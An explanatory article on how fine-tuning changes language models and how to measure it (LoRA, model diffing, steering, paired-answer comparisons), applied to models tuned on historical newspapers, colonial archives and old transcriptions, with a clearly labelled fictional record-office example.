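# Measuring how fine-tuning changes a language model, and verifying models tuned on historical and archival texts

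## How fine-tuning works and what it means to measure its effect

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a chosen set of texts. Historians, literary scholars and archivists use it to adapt a general model to one body of material, such as a newspaper archive or an author's letters. *Automatic Thematic Indexing of Large Literary Corpora* (2026) describes how researchers tuned models to write index entries for the complete works of Voltaire. They believe their work is among the first systematic attempts of its kind.

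Fine-tuning changes numbers inside the model, and nobody specifies in advance how those changes will affect its behaviour. A model tuned to summarise Victorian news might also pick up Victorian phrasing or opinions, or it might hardly change at all. Measuring the effect of fine-tuning means comparing the model before and after the extra training. Researchers have developed several methods for doing this, mostly on models tuned for chat or models with a deliberately planted behaviour, and seldom on models tuned on historical text.

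### From next-token prediction to a tuned model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "the Mayor and", for instance, a model might give "Corporation" a probability of 0.3 and "Council" 0.1 (invented figures). To produce text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The same model can therefore give different replies to the same prompt, so a single reply from each of two models is poor evidence of how the models differ.

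Pre-training gives the model its general abilities. The training procedure runs through a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and at each position adjusts the model's weights (its stored numbers) to make the actual next token more probable. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) puts the size of such corpora at up to tens of trillions of tokens. A purely pre-trained model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question, so developers usually turn it into a chat model by tuning it further on example conversations and on ratings of its replies.

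Fine-tuning on a scholar's own material repeats the procedure on a much smaller scale, starting from weights that already work. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, state the usual goal for training data that consist of pairs, each with a context x and a target text y. Training changes the weights so as to make this sum, taken over all tokens of all targets, as large as possible:

Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

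In their summarisation example, x is an article and y is its summary. The sum includes only the summary's tokens, and the article serves as context.

Continued pre-training on domain text doesn't use pairs. The archive's text serves as y, x is empty, and every token counts toward the loss. Choosing between pairs and continued pre-training affects what a later measurement is likely to find. Pairing old articles with modern summaries trains the model to write modern prose about them, whereas continued pre-training trains it to write the old prose itself.

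The following example and all its results are fictional, and serve to make the later comparisons concrete. A county record office holds a digitised weekly newspaper, the *Wexcombe Mercury*, for the years 1838 to 1899. The office wants a model that summarises articles and answers readers' questions about them. Its staff download an open chat model (one whose weights the developer has published) and tune it on 20,000 pairs. Each pair matches an article with a summary, or an article and a question with an answer. The starting model is the exact model as it stood before the tuning under study, which here is the chat model. The tuned model is the *Mercury* model.

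### Layers, activations and the residual stream

Inside the model, each token begins as a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms the vector at each position separately. A layer adds its output to the vector it received and does not replace it. For one token, with u₁ standing for the output of the first layer, u₂ for that of the second, and so on:

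final vector = initial vector + u₁ + u₂ + … + output of the last layer

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, gives the same equation but leaves out some rescaling steps for simplicity. The additive form is useful for measurement because a researcher can subtract one model's contribution at any layer from the other's. After the last layer, another matrix turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and the softmax formula converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

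An activation is the vector a model computes at a given layer for a given token. Weights stay fixed once training ends, so the difference between the chat model's weights and the *Mercury* model's weights is the same whatever text they process. Activations exist only while a model processes text, so the difference between two models' activations depends on the text, and may be large on an 1850 market report and negligible on a modern recipe.

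### LoRA

Full fine-tuning can alter every weight, and it leaves the user with a second model as large as the original. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids this. Hu and colleagues freeze each original weight matrix W₀ and learn only a small addition to it, which they write as the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is far smaller than d or k. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 8, W₀ holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold 65,536. For an input x, the layer computes W₀x + BAx. Hu and colleagues also multiply BA by a constant, α/r, so the weight difference is (α/r)BA. B is zero when training begins, so the tuned model starts out identical to the original, and everything BA later contains comes from the tuning. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, applying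 LoRA at rank 4 to two kinds of attention matrix cut the file saved for each tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

LoRA makes the change easier to measure because the scaled BA is the weight difference and is kept separate from W₀. Removing it restores the starting model. Users often merge BA into W₀ so that the tuned model runs at full speed, and they then need a copy of either the starting weights or the LoRA matrices to undo the merge.

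A low rank restricts the form of the update but does not confine its effect to the subject of the training texts. Even if the record office trained only on newspaper articles, the added matrices act on every token the *Mercury* model processes, including those in a question about income tax.

### Choosing the starting model

Nothing in the weights of the *Mercury* model labels a habit with the stage of training it came from. Any attribution to the archive rests on a subtraction, and the result depends on what the staff subtract. Write P for the pre-trained model, C for the chat model its developer made from it, and M for the *Mercury* model. For the weights, the following holds exactly:

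M − P = (C − P) + (M − C)

Comparing M with C therefore measures the effect of the archival tuning alone, while comparing M with P also includes the effect of the developer's chat tuning.

The mistake is easy to make because much of the published work uses a pre-trained model as its point of reference. Nuti and colleagues do this for their Tuning Contribution (TuCo), a number from 0 to 1 that measures fine-tuning's share in how a model processes one prompt. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the pre-trained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They found features, or learned directions in activation space, for refusals, false information and personal questions. If the record office had compared its model with P, it would probably have found similar features and might have attributed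 them to training on a Victorian newspaper.

The sizes of the two changes do not simply add up, either. Tuning on the *Mercury* could wear away some of the chat training, such as the tendency to decline certain questions. That adds to the model's distance from C, but it can reduce the distance from P because it moves the model partway back toward P.

The comparison with P is the right way to measure how far the finished model has moved from its pre-trained origin. To answer the question about the archive, the finished model has to be compared with C, in the exact version that the staff downloaded, using the same prompts and settings for both models. Using a later release instead would bring the developer's own revisions into the result.

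Whichever starting model the staff choose, subtraction cannot detect what the two models share. Leakage, which is modern knowledge from pre-training that shows up in a model meant to represent an earlier period, may be present in P, C and M. A small difference between C and M is therefore not evidence that the *Mercury* model keeps to the nineteenth century.

### Four questions about a change

Suppose a reader asks the *Mercury* model about a disturbance at the corn market in 1847, and the reply describes the crowd as "the disorderly classes". The staff may want to know how much the tuning changed the model, what it changed, whether the change caused this phrase, and which training texts contributed to it. These are separate questions, and evidence on one often does little to answer the others.

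A measure of how much fine-tuning changed a model gives a number, such as the size of the weight difference or the TuCo value for a given prompt, but does not describe what changed. The number also depends on where one measures. Nuti and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can considerably alter a model's intermediate vectors without visibly affecting the next-token probabilities. Those alterations may still influence later tokens.

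The staff need a description of what changed, for example that the tuned model passes moral judgement on crowds more readily than the chat model did. Model diffing looks for such descriptions inside the models. Barez and colleagues define it as the search for features, or for circuits (groups of components that together carry out a computation), that only one of the models has or that the two models use differently. One tool for this is the crosscoder, a small network trained on the activations of both models at once. They also warn that detecting a feature for "confessing previous faults" in a tuned model but not in the original does not establish that the tuned model uses the feature, or that the original had no internal representation that could push it towards the same behaviour.

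Causation calls for an intervention. The chat model might also have written "the disorderly classes", perhaps because the article in the prompt contains the phrase and the model copied it. With LoRA the staff can test this directly: remove BA, keep the prompt and settings, and generate the reply many times with and without it. If the phrase becomes rare once BA is gone, the tuning as a whole made the difference. Steering allows a narrower test. The researcher adds a multiple of one chosen vector to the activations while the model writes,

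new activation = activation + α × vector

and observes whether the behaviour grows or fades as α changes (this α sets the strength of the intervention and has nothing to do with LoRA's constant). Barez and colleagues accept steering as evidence of causal influence, with two reservations. A direction that works on one kind of text may fail on another, and a single intervention may disturb several features together.

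Removing BA cannot show which articles the model learned the phrase from. A text search can find every article in the training set that contains the phrase, but the model may not have learned it from all of them, and may already have known it from pre-training. Other methods estimate how the model's prediction would change if one training text had been given slightly more weight. Barez and colleagues treat the two approaches as complementary, since text matching detects possible memorisation and the estimates can identify influential texts that share no wording with the reply.

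### What each comparison requires

Which of these questions the staff can pursue depends on how much of the two models they can get at.

| Material compared | What the researcher needs | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text outputs | The ability to send the same prompts to both models | Differences in content, wording and behaviour | Changes that no prompt happened to bring out |
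| Token probabilities | Both models' next-token scores on the same text | Shifts too small to alter the words the model writes | Where in the model the shift arises |
| Activations | Both models on a machine where the researcher can record and alter internal vectors | Changed features, contributions by layer, results of steering | Changes that appear only on other texts |
| Weights | Both sets of weights, or the starting weights and the LoRA matrices | The place and size of the update, without any prompts | What the update does to a given text |

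Anyone with both sets of weights and a machine large enough to run the models can obtain everything else in the table. But deeper access does not always produce a better description. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model read replies from two models and describe how they differed. This worked about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into features, and it typically identified more abstract differences in behaviour. They did not study historical text, but nothing in the procedure prevents its use there.

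A base model and its fine-tuned version must be given the same text for their token probabilities to be comparable. If each model writes its own reply, the two replies soon diverge, and the probabilities after that point are based on different contexts. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the logits that the two models assign after the same stretches of text, then ranks the tokens whose logits the tuning changed most.

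A commercial provider that hosts the tuned model may withhold most of this. One customer was told in an unofficial reply on OpenAI's developer forum (*Fine-Tuning Model new prompt to view*) that he could not download his tuned model and could only call it by name. Without the weights, the staff cannot record activations, steer the model or remove BA. OpenAI can return log probabilities for the tokens of the model's reply and, according to its archived guide *Using logprobs* (2023), for up to five likely alternatives at each position. *Diff Mining* uses more than that. The staff would also have no direct way to score a page of the *Mercury* that they supply themselves, which they would need to do to measure perplexity, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts a given text. They could still compare the tuned model's replies with those of the provider's starting model and search their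 own training file for a phrase.

A customer can tune a model on a hosted service and still keep the weights. Together AI's *Download model* documents a request that gives the customer a compressed copy of the tuned model. Whether a host's terms allow this is something for the record office to check before tuning begins.

A project that tunes a hosted model can also lose access when the provider retires the model. OpenAI plans to shut down its GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models on January 14, 2027, and tuned versions follow the same schedule as their base models. Existing customers cannot start new tuning jobs from January 6. An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Deprecations* list set October 23, 2026 as the removal date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and some smaller models. Microsoft also hosts tuned GPT-4o models, and gives March 31, 2027 as the retirement date for those built on the August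 2024 version. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Everyone else loses the original and tuned models together, so a scholar who wants to check a published claim about such a model has only the saved replies. The record office uses an open model, so it can deposit the starting weights and the small LoRA file alongside the newspaper scans.

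## Why historical and archival research needs these measurements

Suppose a historian asks the *Mercury* model how people in Wexcombe explained cholera in 1848, and the reply mentions contaminated water. Most doctors of the time blamed foul air, so if the newspaper did carry the water theory that year, the historian has found something new about a provincial town. But modern accounts of cholera nearly always mention water, and the starting model's pre-training text probably included many of them. The historian cannot tell from the reply alone whether the idea came from the newspaper or from those accounts.

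The same mistake can affect numerical data. *Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026) tests whether a model's climate ratings of old quotations reflect conditions in the quotation's century or are skewed towards those of today. The models overestimated historical warmth. A climate historian who built a temperature series from such ratings would be treating some present-day warmth as evidence about the past.

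Scholars want models of this kind. In December 2025, the nonprofit research funder Schmidt Sciences (2025) awarded $11 million to as many as 23 teams working on AI in the humanities. Some of these teams plan to train models on texts from particular periods.

### Period style and period content

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested three ways of getting a model to write like the early twentieth century. They took passages from books first published between 1905 and 1914 and had each model continue them. They only prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o, giving it the date and one or twenty examples of period prose. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a smaller commercial model, on about 2,000 passages paired with their real continuations. They also used GPT-1914, a small model (774 million weights) trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 (about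 26.5 billion tokens).

People are not good at dating short passages, so the team trained another model, a version of RoBERTa, to estimate when a text was published. They then compared the spread of estimated dates for each model's continuations with the spread for the real passages, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = ½(P + Q)

P and Q are the two distributions of dates, and the result is zero when they are identical. GPT-4o's continuations scored 0.310 after one example and 0.350 after twenty, and their estimated dates peaked in the twenty-first century. GPT-1914 scored 0.006, and the tuned GPT-4o-mini scored 0.002.

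Prompting therefore failed even on style. In a University of Illinois School of Information Sciences announcement of a project to build and test models of past periods, Underwood blames caricature, saying that a model that has to talk like a Victorian "will use elaborate syntax and talk about propriety", which most Victorians seldom did. Telling a model to disregard modern knowledge also falls short, leaving a 52% gap to true ignorance according to a finding by Li and colleagues cited in *Reading or Remembering?* (2026).

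The tuned model's excellent score is weak evidence that the content of its writing fits the period, because the judge was trained only to predict dates. Underwood and colleagues suspect that the judge relied on coarse features of style. It could easily miss an idea from 2020 expressed in the prose of 1910.

They therefore turned to human readers, and chose 250 passages on subjects that people understood differently a century ago. One was an encyclopedia entry on Alsace, then part of Germany. Another was on beri-beri, which many writers then blamed on a fungus rather than poor diet. They wrote a question for each passage and tuned five copies of GPT-4o-mini on the question-passage pairs, holding out a different fifth of the questions from each, so that no copy answered a question it had trained on.

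Three experts each read 120 answers and decided whether a writer in 1914 could plausibly have produced them. After some practice they agreed 79.4% of the time. But they chose "plausible" twice as often as "not plausible", so chance would account for much of that agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.554. The experts found the work hard and often had to look things up. Some of the questions they faced had no clear answer, such as "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?"

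A company that tunes a model for customer service can ask its customers whether the replies sound right. No one who was an adult in 1914 is still alive, so historians have to rely on specialists, who know the period from its surviving texts and disagree about it. The ratings also lacked a baseline because the readers did not rate any real passages.

In a second test, new experts saw four unlabelled answers to each question, three from models and one from a period source, and picked the one they thought was authentic. Random guessing would give each source about 25% of the choices.

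| Source of the answer | Rated plausible for 1914 | Picked as the authentic text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, untuned | 48.3% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, untuned | 64.2% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, tuned | 80.0% | 30% |
| Real prose, 1905–1914 | not rated | 56% |

Tuning made a large difference, but readers could still tell the tuned model's answers from the authentic ones more than half the time. The gap between 30% and 56% was statistically significant. Experts took the tuned model's answer for the authentic one in 30% of cases, so a historian cannot count on spotting an anachronism by reading replies one at a time.

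Underwood and colleagues tentatively conclude that reliable simulation of the past may require pre-training on period prose. Their human tests show that tuning falls short, but the tests did not include GPT-1914, so they do not show that period-only training would do better with the same readers. The team tuned a hosted model, so they could not inspect its internals to see what the tuning had changed.

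### Leakage after tuning

Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, measured leakage directly, one word meaning at a time. They made five collections of 10 million training tokens each from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly out-of-copyright books, covering 1750–1820, 1820–1850, 1850–1880, 1880–1910 and 1910–1940. For each period, they trained small models (345 million weights) from scratch and tuned Llama 3 8B, a modern open model from Meta, on the same text with a variant of LoRA.

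Their test uses the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which gives the year in which each sense of a word first appeared in writing. A model sees an example sentence with a word missing near the end, and passes if the right word is among its 100 likeliest completions. For a model whose period ends in year t:

leakage = share of senses first recorded after t that the model completes

recall = share of senses first recorded in or before t that the model completes

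normalised leakage = leakage / recall

The completion rate for later senses is divided by the rate for earlier ones because a stronger model fills more gaps for senses of every date. In an invented example, a model that completes 30% of later senses and 60% of earlier ones has a normalised leakage of 0.5, while a model that completes 10% and 40% has one of 0.25.

The tuned models leaked more, with or without the correction. One sentence, about the police towing a car to a "pound", uses the word in a sense that the dictionary first records in 1970. Llama tuned on texts from 1750 to 1820 ranked "pound" first, while the models trained from scratch on the same texts did not rank it in their top 100. A correct guess is not always leakage, though. In a sentence about an athlete who won three gold and a "silver", the models trained from scratch ranked "silver" at about 12, probably because "gold"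 suggests it.

The tuned models were also far larger, but size alone does not explain the difference. Fittschen and colleagues tuned an existing small model of the same design as their own, and it too leaked more than the models trained from scratch.

A historian who had only tuned models could miss a change in what a word meant. In a sentence from 1837, people call an illness of pigs "cholera". The model trained from scratch for 1750–1820 ranked that word 12th, the models for the next three periods ranked it much lower or left it out of the top 100, and the model for 1910–1940 left it out altogether. Fittschen and colleagues connect the decline with the narrowing of "cholera" from a set of symptoms, which animals could share, to one human infection. But the tuned models ranked the word between 11th and 19th in every period, and Llama ranked it 8th before any tuning.

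This evidence comes from one sentence, and the ranks from the models trained from scratch fluctuate in the middle periods. Fittschen and colleagues treat the pattern as a hypothesis and checked it against the words that surround "cholera" in the training texts. The comparison with untuned Llama still shows how little 10 million tokens of period text changed the model on this point.

### Training only on period text

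Fittschen and colleagues recommend that scholars who need a firm boundary between periods train a model from scratch. A model cannot leak information that its training text never contained. Training from scratch also takes little compute at this scale. One model took about four and a half hours on a single graphics processor, compared with about eight hours for tuning Llama.

The models are weaker, however. They scored between 0.70 and 0.74 on BLiMP, a grammar test in which a model should give the correct sentence of a pair the higher probability. The tuned models for the four periods after 1820 scored between 0.81 and 0.84. Like any purely pre-trained model, the weaker models only continue text, so the record office could not use one to write summaries or answer readers' questions.

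More text helps, but a single archive rarely has enough. GPT-1914 took 90 hours to train on eight processors, at an estimated cost of $1,440, and its prose is still less coherent than GPT-4o's. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a much larger period model, with 13 billion weights. It was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, according to its model page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*. At 40,000 words an issue (an invented figure), 62 years of the *Mercury* would come to about 130 million words, less than 1% of what GPT-1914 used. The record office would have to add text from elsewhere, and the staff would again have to work out where a pattern in the replies came from, this time the *Mercury* or thousands of other Victorian publications.

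Period-only training also depends on correct dates, which are hard to guarantee across billions of words. AI Beat's *talkie 1930 vintage llm* (2026) reports that talkie's developers acknowledge an imperfect filter. The model contains some information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the Second World War, despite its 1930 cutoff. Fittschen and colleagues used a language model to estimate each book's publication date, and 81% of its estimates on a hand-checked sample were within ten years of the reference date. Some later books have probably ended up in earlier collections. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, applied extensive date filtering to a corpus of 54 billion tokens and still built a test of whether their model contained information from after its cutoff.

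Teaching a period model to hold a conversation can introduce modern influences. The talkie team took its example conversations from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, but then used another language model to judge the replies during further training. If that judge was a modern model, the period model may have picked up its preferences. Underwood and colleagues add that there are no authentic examples to imitate of a conversation between a twenty-first-century questioner and someone from 1914, so some modern influence may be unavoidable.

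A later benchmark, *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that period-only and commercial models have different strengths. It tested how well models represent English-language contexts from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to ready-made answers, but commercial models were well ahead when the models had to write their own. None was fully persuasive. *Chronologic* is also only one of several tests, and their results disagree. *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (2026) examines five benchmarks of historical competence and notes that some evaluations suggest expert-level performance while others find dramatic failures of historical reasoning.

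The case for tuning a modern model is mostly practical. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens spent $29.50 tuning models for their human tests, using roughly 200 passages per model. They consider tuned models inadequate for historical research at present, but think they may be good enough for projects that only need to avoid a jarring modern style. A tuned model could also reasonably serve as a finding aid, if readers can trace each answer to an article and check it. The risk is greater when the model's own behaviour is the evidence, as when a historian tunes a model on one newspaper and treats its opinions as those of the readership. That historian needs to know how much of the behaviour was present before tuning.

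Tuning makes that comparison possible because the starting model still exists. A model trained from scratch has no earlier version to compare it with, so the talkie team had to train a second model on modern text, with the same design and amount of computation, to let researchers see which behaviour comes from old text.

### Old spelling and old categories

Tuning may damage what a model had already learned about an archive. In *Out-of-Tune rather than Fine-Tuned*, Verkijk and Vossen (2026) studied the archives of the Dutch East India Company, which traded and held colonies around the Indian Ocean from 1602 to 1799. Its clerks wrote before Dutch had fixed spelling, and the software that transcribed their handwriting added errors. The researchers used 280 handwritten pages in which experts had marked ships, places, goods, dates and the roles of people in events.

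They compared six encoder models, which turn text into vectors but do not write. If a model has captured the Company's world, the vectors for its commodities should be more alike than those for random strings. Raw similarity is misleading, because random strings already average 0.44 in one model and 0.99 in another. Verkijk and Vossen therefore calculated a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = (average similarity within the category − average similarity of random strings) / standard deviation for random strings

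A score of 1 means that the category is one standard deviation more alike than chance, and a negative score means that it is less alike. The last layer of each model gave these results before any tuning for a task:

| Model | Pre-training text | Places | Ships | Commodities | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloBERTise | The Company's archives only | 0.96 | 0.86 | 1.25 | 0.67 |
| GysBERT | Almost 500 years of Dutch | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
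| BERTje | Modern Dutch | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| RobBERT | Modern Dutch | −0.25 | −0.31 | −0.84 | 0.44 |
| mBERT | Many modern languages | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| XLM-R | Many modern languages | −0.36 | −0.19 | −0.48 | 0.32 |

For this archive, the relevance of the pre-training text mattered more than its amount. GloBERTise had the least pre-training text of the six models and the best scores on everything except dates. XLM-R, the larger of the two multilingual models, did worse than mBERT.

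Spelling causes trouble because a model cuts unfamiliar words into pieces. RobBERT splits "olij", a spelling of the word for oil, into "ol" and "ij", and it splits "oliphanten" (elephants) into pieces that also begin with "ol". It rates oil and elephants as slightly more alike (0.82) than the two spellings of oil, "olie" and "olij" (0.80). Tuning does not normally change how a model cuts up words, so the problem remains afterwards. Word splitting cannot explain everything, however, because GloBERTise and RobBERT cut the names of commodities into similar numbers of pieces (1,004 and 1,131) but have very different scores for that category. Verkijk and Vossen attribute most of the difference to knowledge of the Company's world.

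Verkijk and Vossen expected tuning to make the categories more distinct. In a version of GloBERTise tuned to label names in the archive, the score instead fell from 0.96 to −1.13 for places, from 0.86 to −1.84 for ships and from 1.25 to −0.57 for commodities. Yet earlier work that they cite found that GloBERTise, once tuned, labelled such names better than much larger multilingual models. The model labelled names well even though its vectors no longer grouped ships with ships. Verkijk and Vossen suspect that it relied on shortcuts specific to the task, possibly after forgetting some of what it learned in pre-training.

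Those figures make the evidence for forgetting look clearer than it is. The score is relative, so it falls if the model represents ships as less alike or random strings as more alike. It also depends on the layer. In three models tuned to label roles in events, such as who enslaved whom, 21 of 24 scores in the last layer fell. But in layers 2 to 4, 13 of the 16 scores for the two multilingual models rose, mostly by a little. Nobody has yet repeated the test on models that write text.

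Even so, a historian who used the tuned GloBERTise to study which goods the Company's clerks thought of as similar could mistake an effect of the labelling task for evidence about the clerks, and publish it. The untuned version carries a different risk. Verkijk and Vossen warn that a model trained on these archives will probably represent people as a kind of commodity, because the Company did. That association would be a serious problem in a public search tool, but a historian of slavery may want to study it, and needs to be sure that it comes from the archive.

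### Translations and transcriptions

Tuning can also help with the same archives. Lip, de Boer and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning large-language models for early modern Dutch translation*, tuned open models on court testimonies that the Company recorded in Cochin, India, between 1680 and 1792. They had only 1,281 Dutch sentences with expert English translations for both training and testing.

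They scored 230 test sentences in two ways. BERTScore matches each word of the model's translation with the word in the expert's version whose vector is closest, then does the same in the other direction. METEOR counts identical words, shared stems, synonyms and paraphrases as matches, and deducts points if the matches are scattered. A tuned version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, scored highest on both. Tuning raised its average scores by 8 to 10 points and made its scores vary less from sentence to sentence. Tuned Llama 3 8B came second, with untuned GPT-4o close behind.

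The tuning method mattered as much as the texts. Lip and colleagues also tuned Llama 3 8B with ORPO, which rewards preferred translations over rejected ones. The resulting model's average BERTScore was 0.617 and its METEOR score was 0.405, about 0.20 to 0.35 lower than the scores of the models tuned in the ordinary way. The researchers suspect a mismatch between the training and testing prompts, too few examples and conservative settings. Historians and archivists therefore cannot reliably judge what a model has learned just by knowing which archive it was tuned on.

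David Grantsaan, a specialist in Early Modern Dutch and a co-author of the article, reviewed every model's translations of all 230 sentences. Tuned Mistral translated much of the legal language well, turning "gesw: clerq" into "sworn clerk", but sometimes copied the Dutch instead of translating it. In some cases, the best translation depends on what a scholar wants. Tuned Llama left the legal term "largatie" in Dutch, which Lip and colleagues describe as both faithful preservation and incomplete translation. GPT-4o translated "Hoogheemraadschap" as "Water Board", which is easier to read but no longer shows that the term refers to a particular Dutch institution.

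Lip and colleagues conclude that automatic scores miss errors in names, abbreviations and legal terms, which are often the details a historian needs. Only one reader judged the translations, so we don't know whether other specialists would agree. The training and test sentences all come from court testimony, and the models might do worse on private letters or ships' logs. Lip and colleagues present the translations as drafts for experts to correct, and their results support that use.

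Software can introduce modern habits into an archive even earlier, when it turns page images into text. In *Building Historical Corpora with Multimodal LLMs*, Levchenko (2025) had 11 general-purpose models transcribe 1,030 pages from Russian books of 1750 to 1800. Older text-recognition programs got about 22% to 46% of characters wrong. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 3.36% wrong overall, but 9.83% of the characters specific to the period.

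Many of these errors were modernisations. A reform in 1918 removed several letters from Russian, and later editors reprinted older literature in the new spelling, so the models had probably seen few texts in the old spelling. The models replaced the old letter ѣ with modern е and dropped the hard sign ъ from the ends of words. The letter ї, which printers were gradually abandoning during those decades, survived in 2% to 30% of cases, depending on the model. A scholar who used the transcriptions to date its disappearance would get the wrong date.

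Some models made the opposite mistake and inserted medieval letters that Peter the Great's reform had abolished by 1710. Describing the period in the prompt helped them keep genuine old letters, but its effect on the inserted ones was not statistically significant. Levchenko concludes that the models treat "old" Russian as a single style. *The Latin Language Evolved Over Time, Masked Models Disregard That* (Cuscito, Ferrara and Ruskov, 2025) reports a similar problem with Latin. Companies have since replaced the models tested on Russian, and newer ones may do better.

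A small tuned model already did better. After training on 575 corrected pages, it got 1.83% of characters wrong on unseen pages. The comparison may slightly favour this model, because Levchenko made the reference text by hand-correcting the model's own output, so any error she missed would count in its favour. The overall error rate also does not measure how often the model modernised a letter.

Transcription affects every later comparison the record office makes. Suppose the transcription software changed "shew" to "show" throughout the *Mercury* before the staff tuned their model. By comparing the tuned model with the starting model, the staff could correctly trace a preference for "show" to the training texts, but they might then wrongly attribute it to Victorian printers. To find the mistake, they would have to check a sample of the transcriptions against the page images.

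## Comparing what the two models say

The record office can learn a good deal about the *Mercury* model without looking inside it. The staff give the starting model and the tuned model the same material, then compare their scores, their replies or the probabilities they assign to each possible next word. These comparisons depend on which texts and questions the staff choose.

### Task scores

Before tuning, the staff set aside material that the model will never train on, such as 200 questions about *Mercury* articles with answers that an archivist has checked. Suppose the starting model answers 120 correctly and the tuned model answers 140. The net gain of 20 could come from 35 questions that only the tuned model got right, minus 15 that only the starting model got right. Those 15 are worth reading because they may point to something the tuning damaged.

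McNemar's test, which Luo and colleagues used to compare models trained on historical text, ignores the questions on which two models agree. With b for the questions that only the tuned model got right and c for those that only the starting model got right:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (35 − 15)² / 50 = 8

If the tuning had made no real difference, a value this large would turn up about once in 200 trials.

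The wording of a test can affect a model's score as much as its subject does. Luo and colleagues removed the examples that depended on modern knowledge from HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite 2,048 of the remaining examples in older prose. The score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0% after the rewriting. The score of TypewriterLM, the team's own 7.24-billion-weight model trained on text from 1700 to 1913, rose from 36.2% to 40.0%. The older version may be pastiche, since a modern model wrote it, but the scenes were meant to be equally difficult. If the *Mercury* model did worse than its starting model on a modern benchmark, some of the loss might likewise come from style rather than weaker reasoning.

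The choice of score can even reverse the verdict on a tuned model. Backer and Hyman (2025), in *Bootstrapping AI*, tuned small open models to correct the output of Tesseract, a text-recognition program. Their material was the correspondence of Samuel Gompers, the American union leader, which survives in poor office copies. Each training pair matched Tesseract's reading of a letter with a better transcription, made either by a volunteer or by a large commercial or open model. They scored the results on 1,000 other letters with these two measures, among others:

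word error rate = (inserted + deleted + substituted words) / words in the correct text

precision = correct words in the output / all words in the output

The BART model, tuned on 10,000 transcriptions by Meta's Llama 3.2, cut the median word error rate from 23.9% to 15.5%. But the character error rate made the tuning look harmful, as the median rose from 9.4% to 10.8% and the average from 20.1% to 30.3%. Tuning looked beneficial again on precision, where BART's median was 92.6%, not far below the 95.6% of GPT-4o reading the page images directly, and the best tuned models improved on Tesseract by more than 30%.

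Backer and Hyman argue that precision suits historians better, because historians are used to gaps in their sources but not to fabricated text. That describes the discipline fairly, but precision also ignores omissions and word order. If a model correcting a court report drops the "not" from "not guilty", it has invented no words, so its precision is still 100%. Backer and Hyman also checked how well the corrected letters preserved names. ByT5, another small model, had error rates above 80% but still did slightly better on names than BART, perhaps because BART is more prone to inventing text. An archive that wants an index of people should therefore score names directly.

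### Paired answers

A task score measures only what the test was designed to measure. The staff can look for other differences by giving both models the same prompts and reading the replies side by side, without knowing which model wrote which.

The staff should be careful about what they ask readers to judge. In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) describe a model with 1.2 billion weights, trained only on texts from 1800 to 1875. They showed two English scholars 20 paragraphs, half genuine and half generated by the model. One scholar identified every generated passage, and the other mistook 40% of them for genuine ones. Together they rejected 45% of the genuine passages as machine-made. One rejected an excerpt from Dickens because "brick-and-mortar" sounded to him like a phrase from the 1990s. Two readers are too few to establish a rate, but the mistakes suggest that "Which reply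 is more Victorian?" is a poor question. "How do the two replies differ?" is easier to answer and closer to what the staff want to know.

A language model can do the first reading. In the procedure that Kempf and colleagues tested, both models answer 1,000 prompts, and a third model lists the differences within each pair of replies. Software groups similar differences together, and a language model condenses each group into a single claim, such as "the tuned model gives more dangerous advice". Another model then checks the claims on replies to 500 new prompts:

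frequency = pairs in which the behaviour appears / all pairs

accuracy = pairs in which the claim names the right model / pairs in which the behaviour appears

An invented claim might be that the *Mercury* model's replies contain moral judgements of crowds. If this behaviour appeared in 50 of the 500 pairs, and the *Mercury* model's reply showed it more strongly in 45 of those 50, the frequency would be 10% and the accuracy 90%. If the tuning had made no difference, the accuracy would be about 50%.

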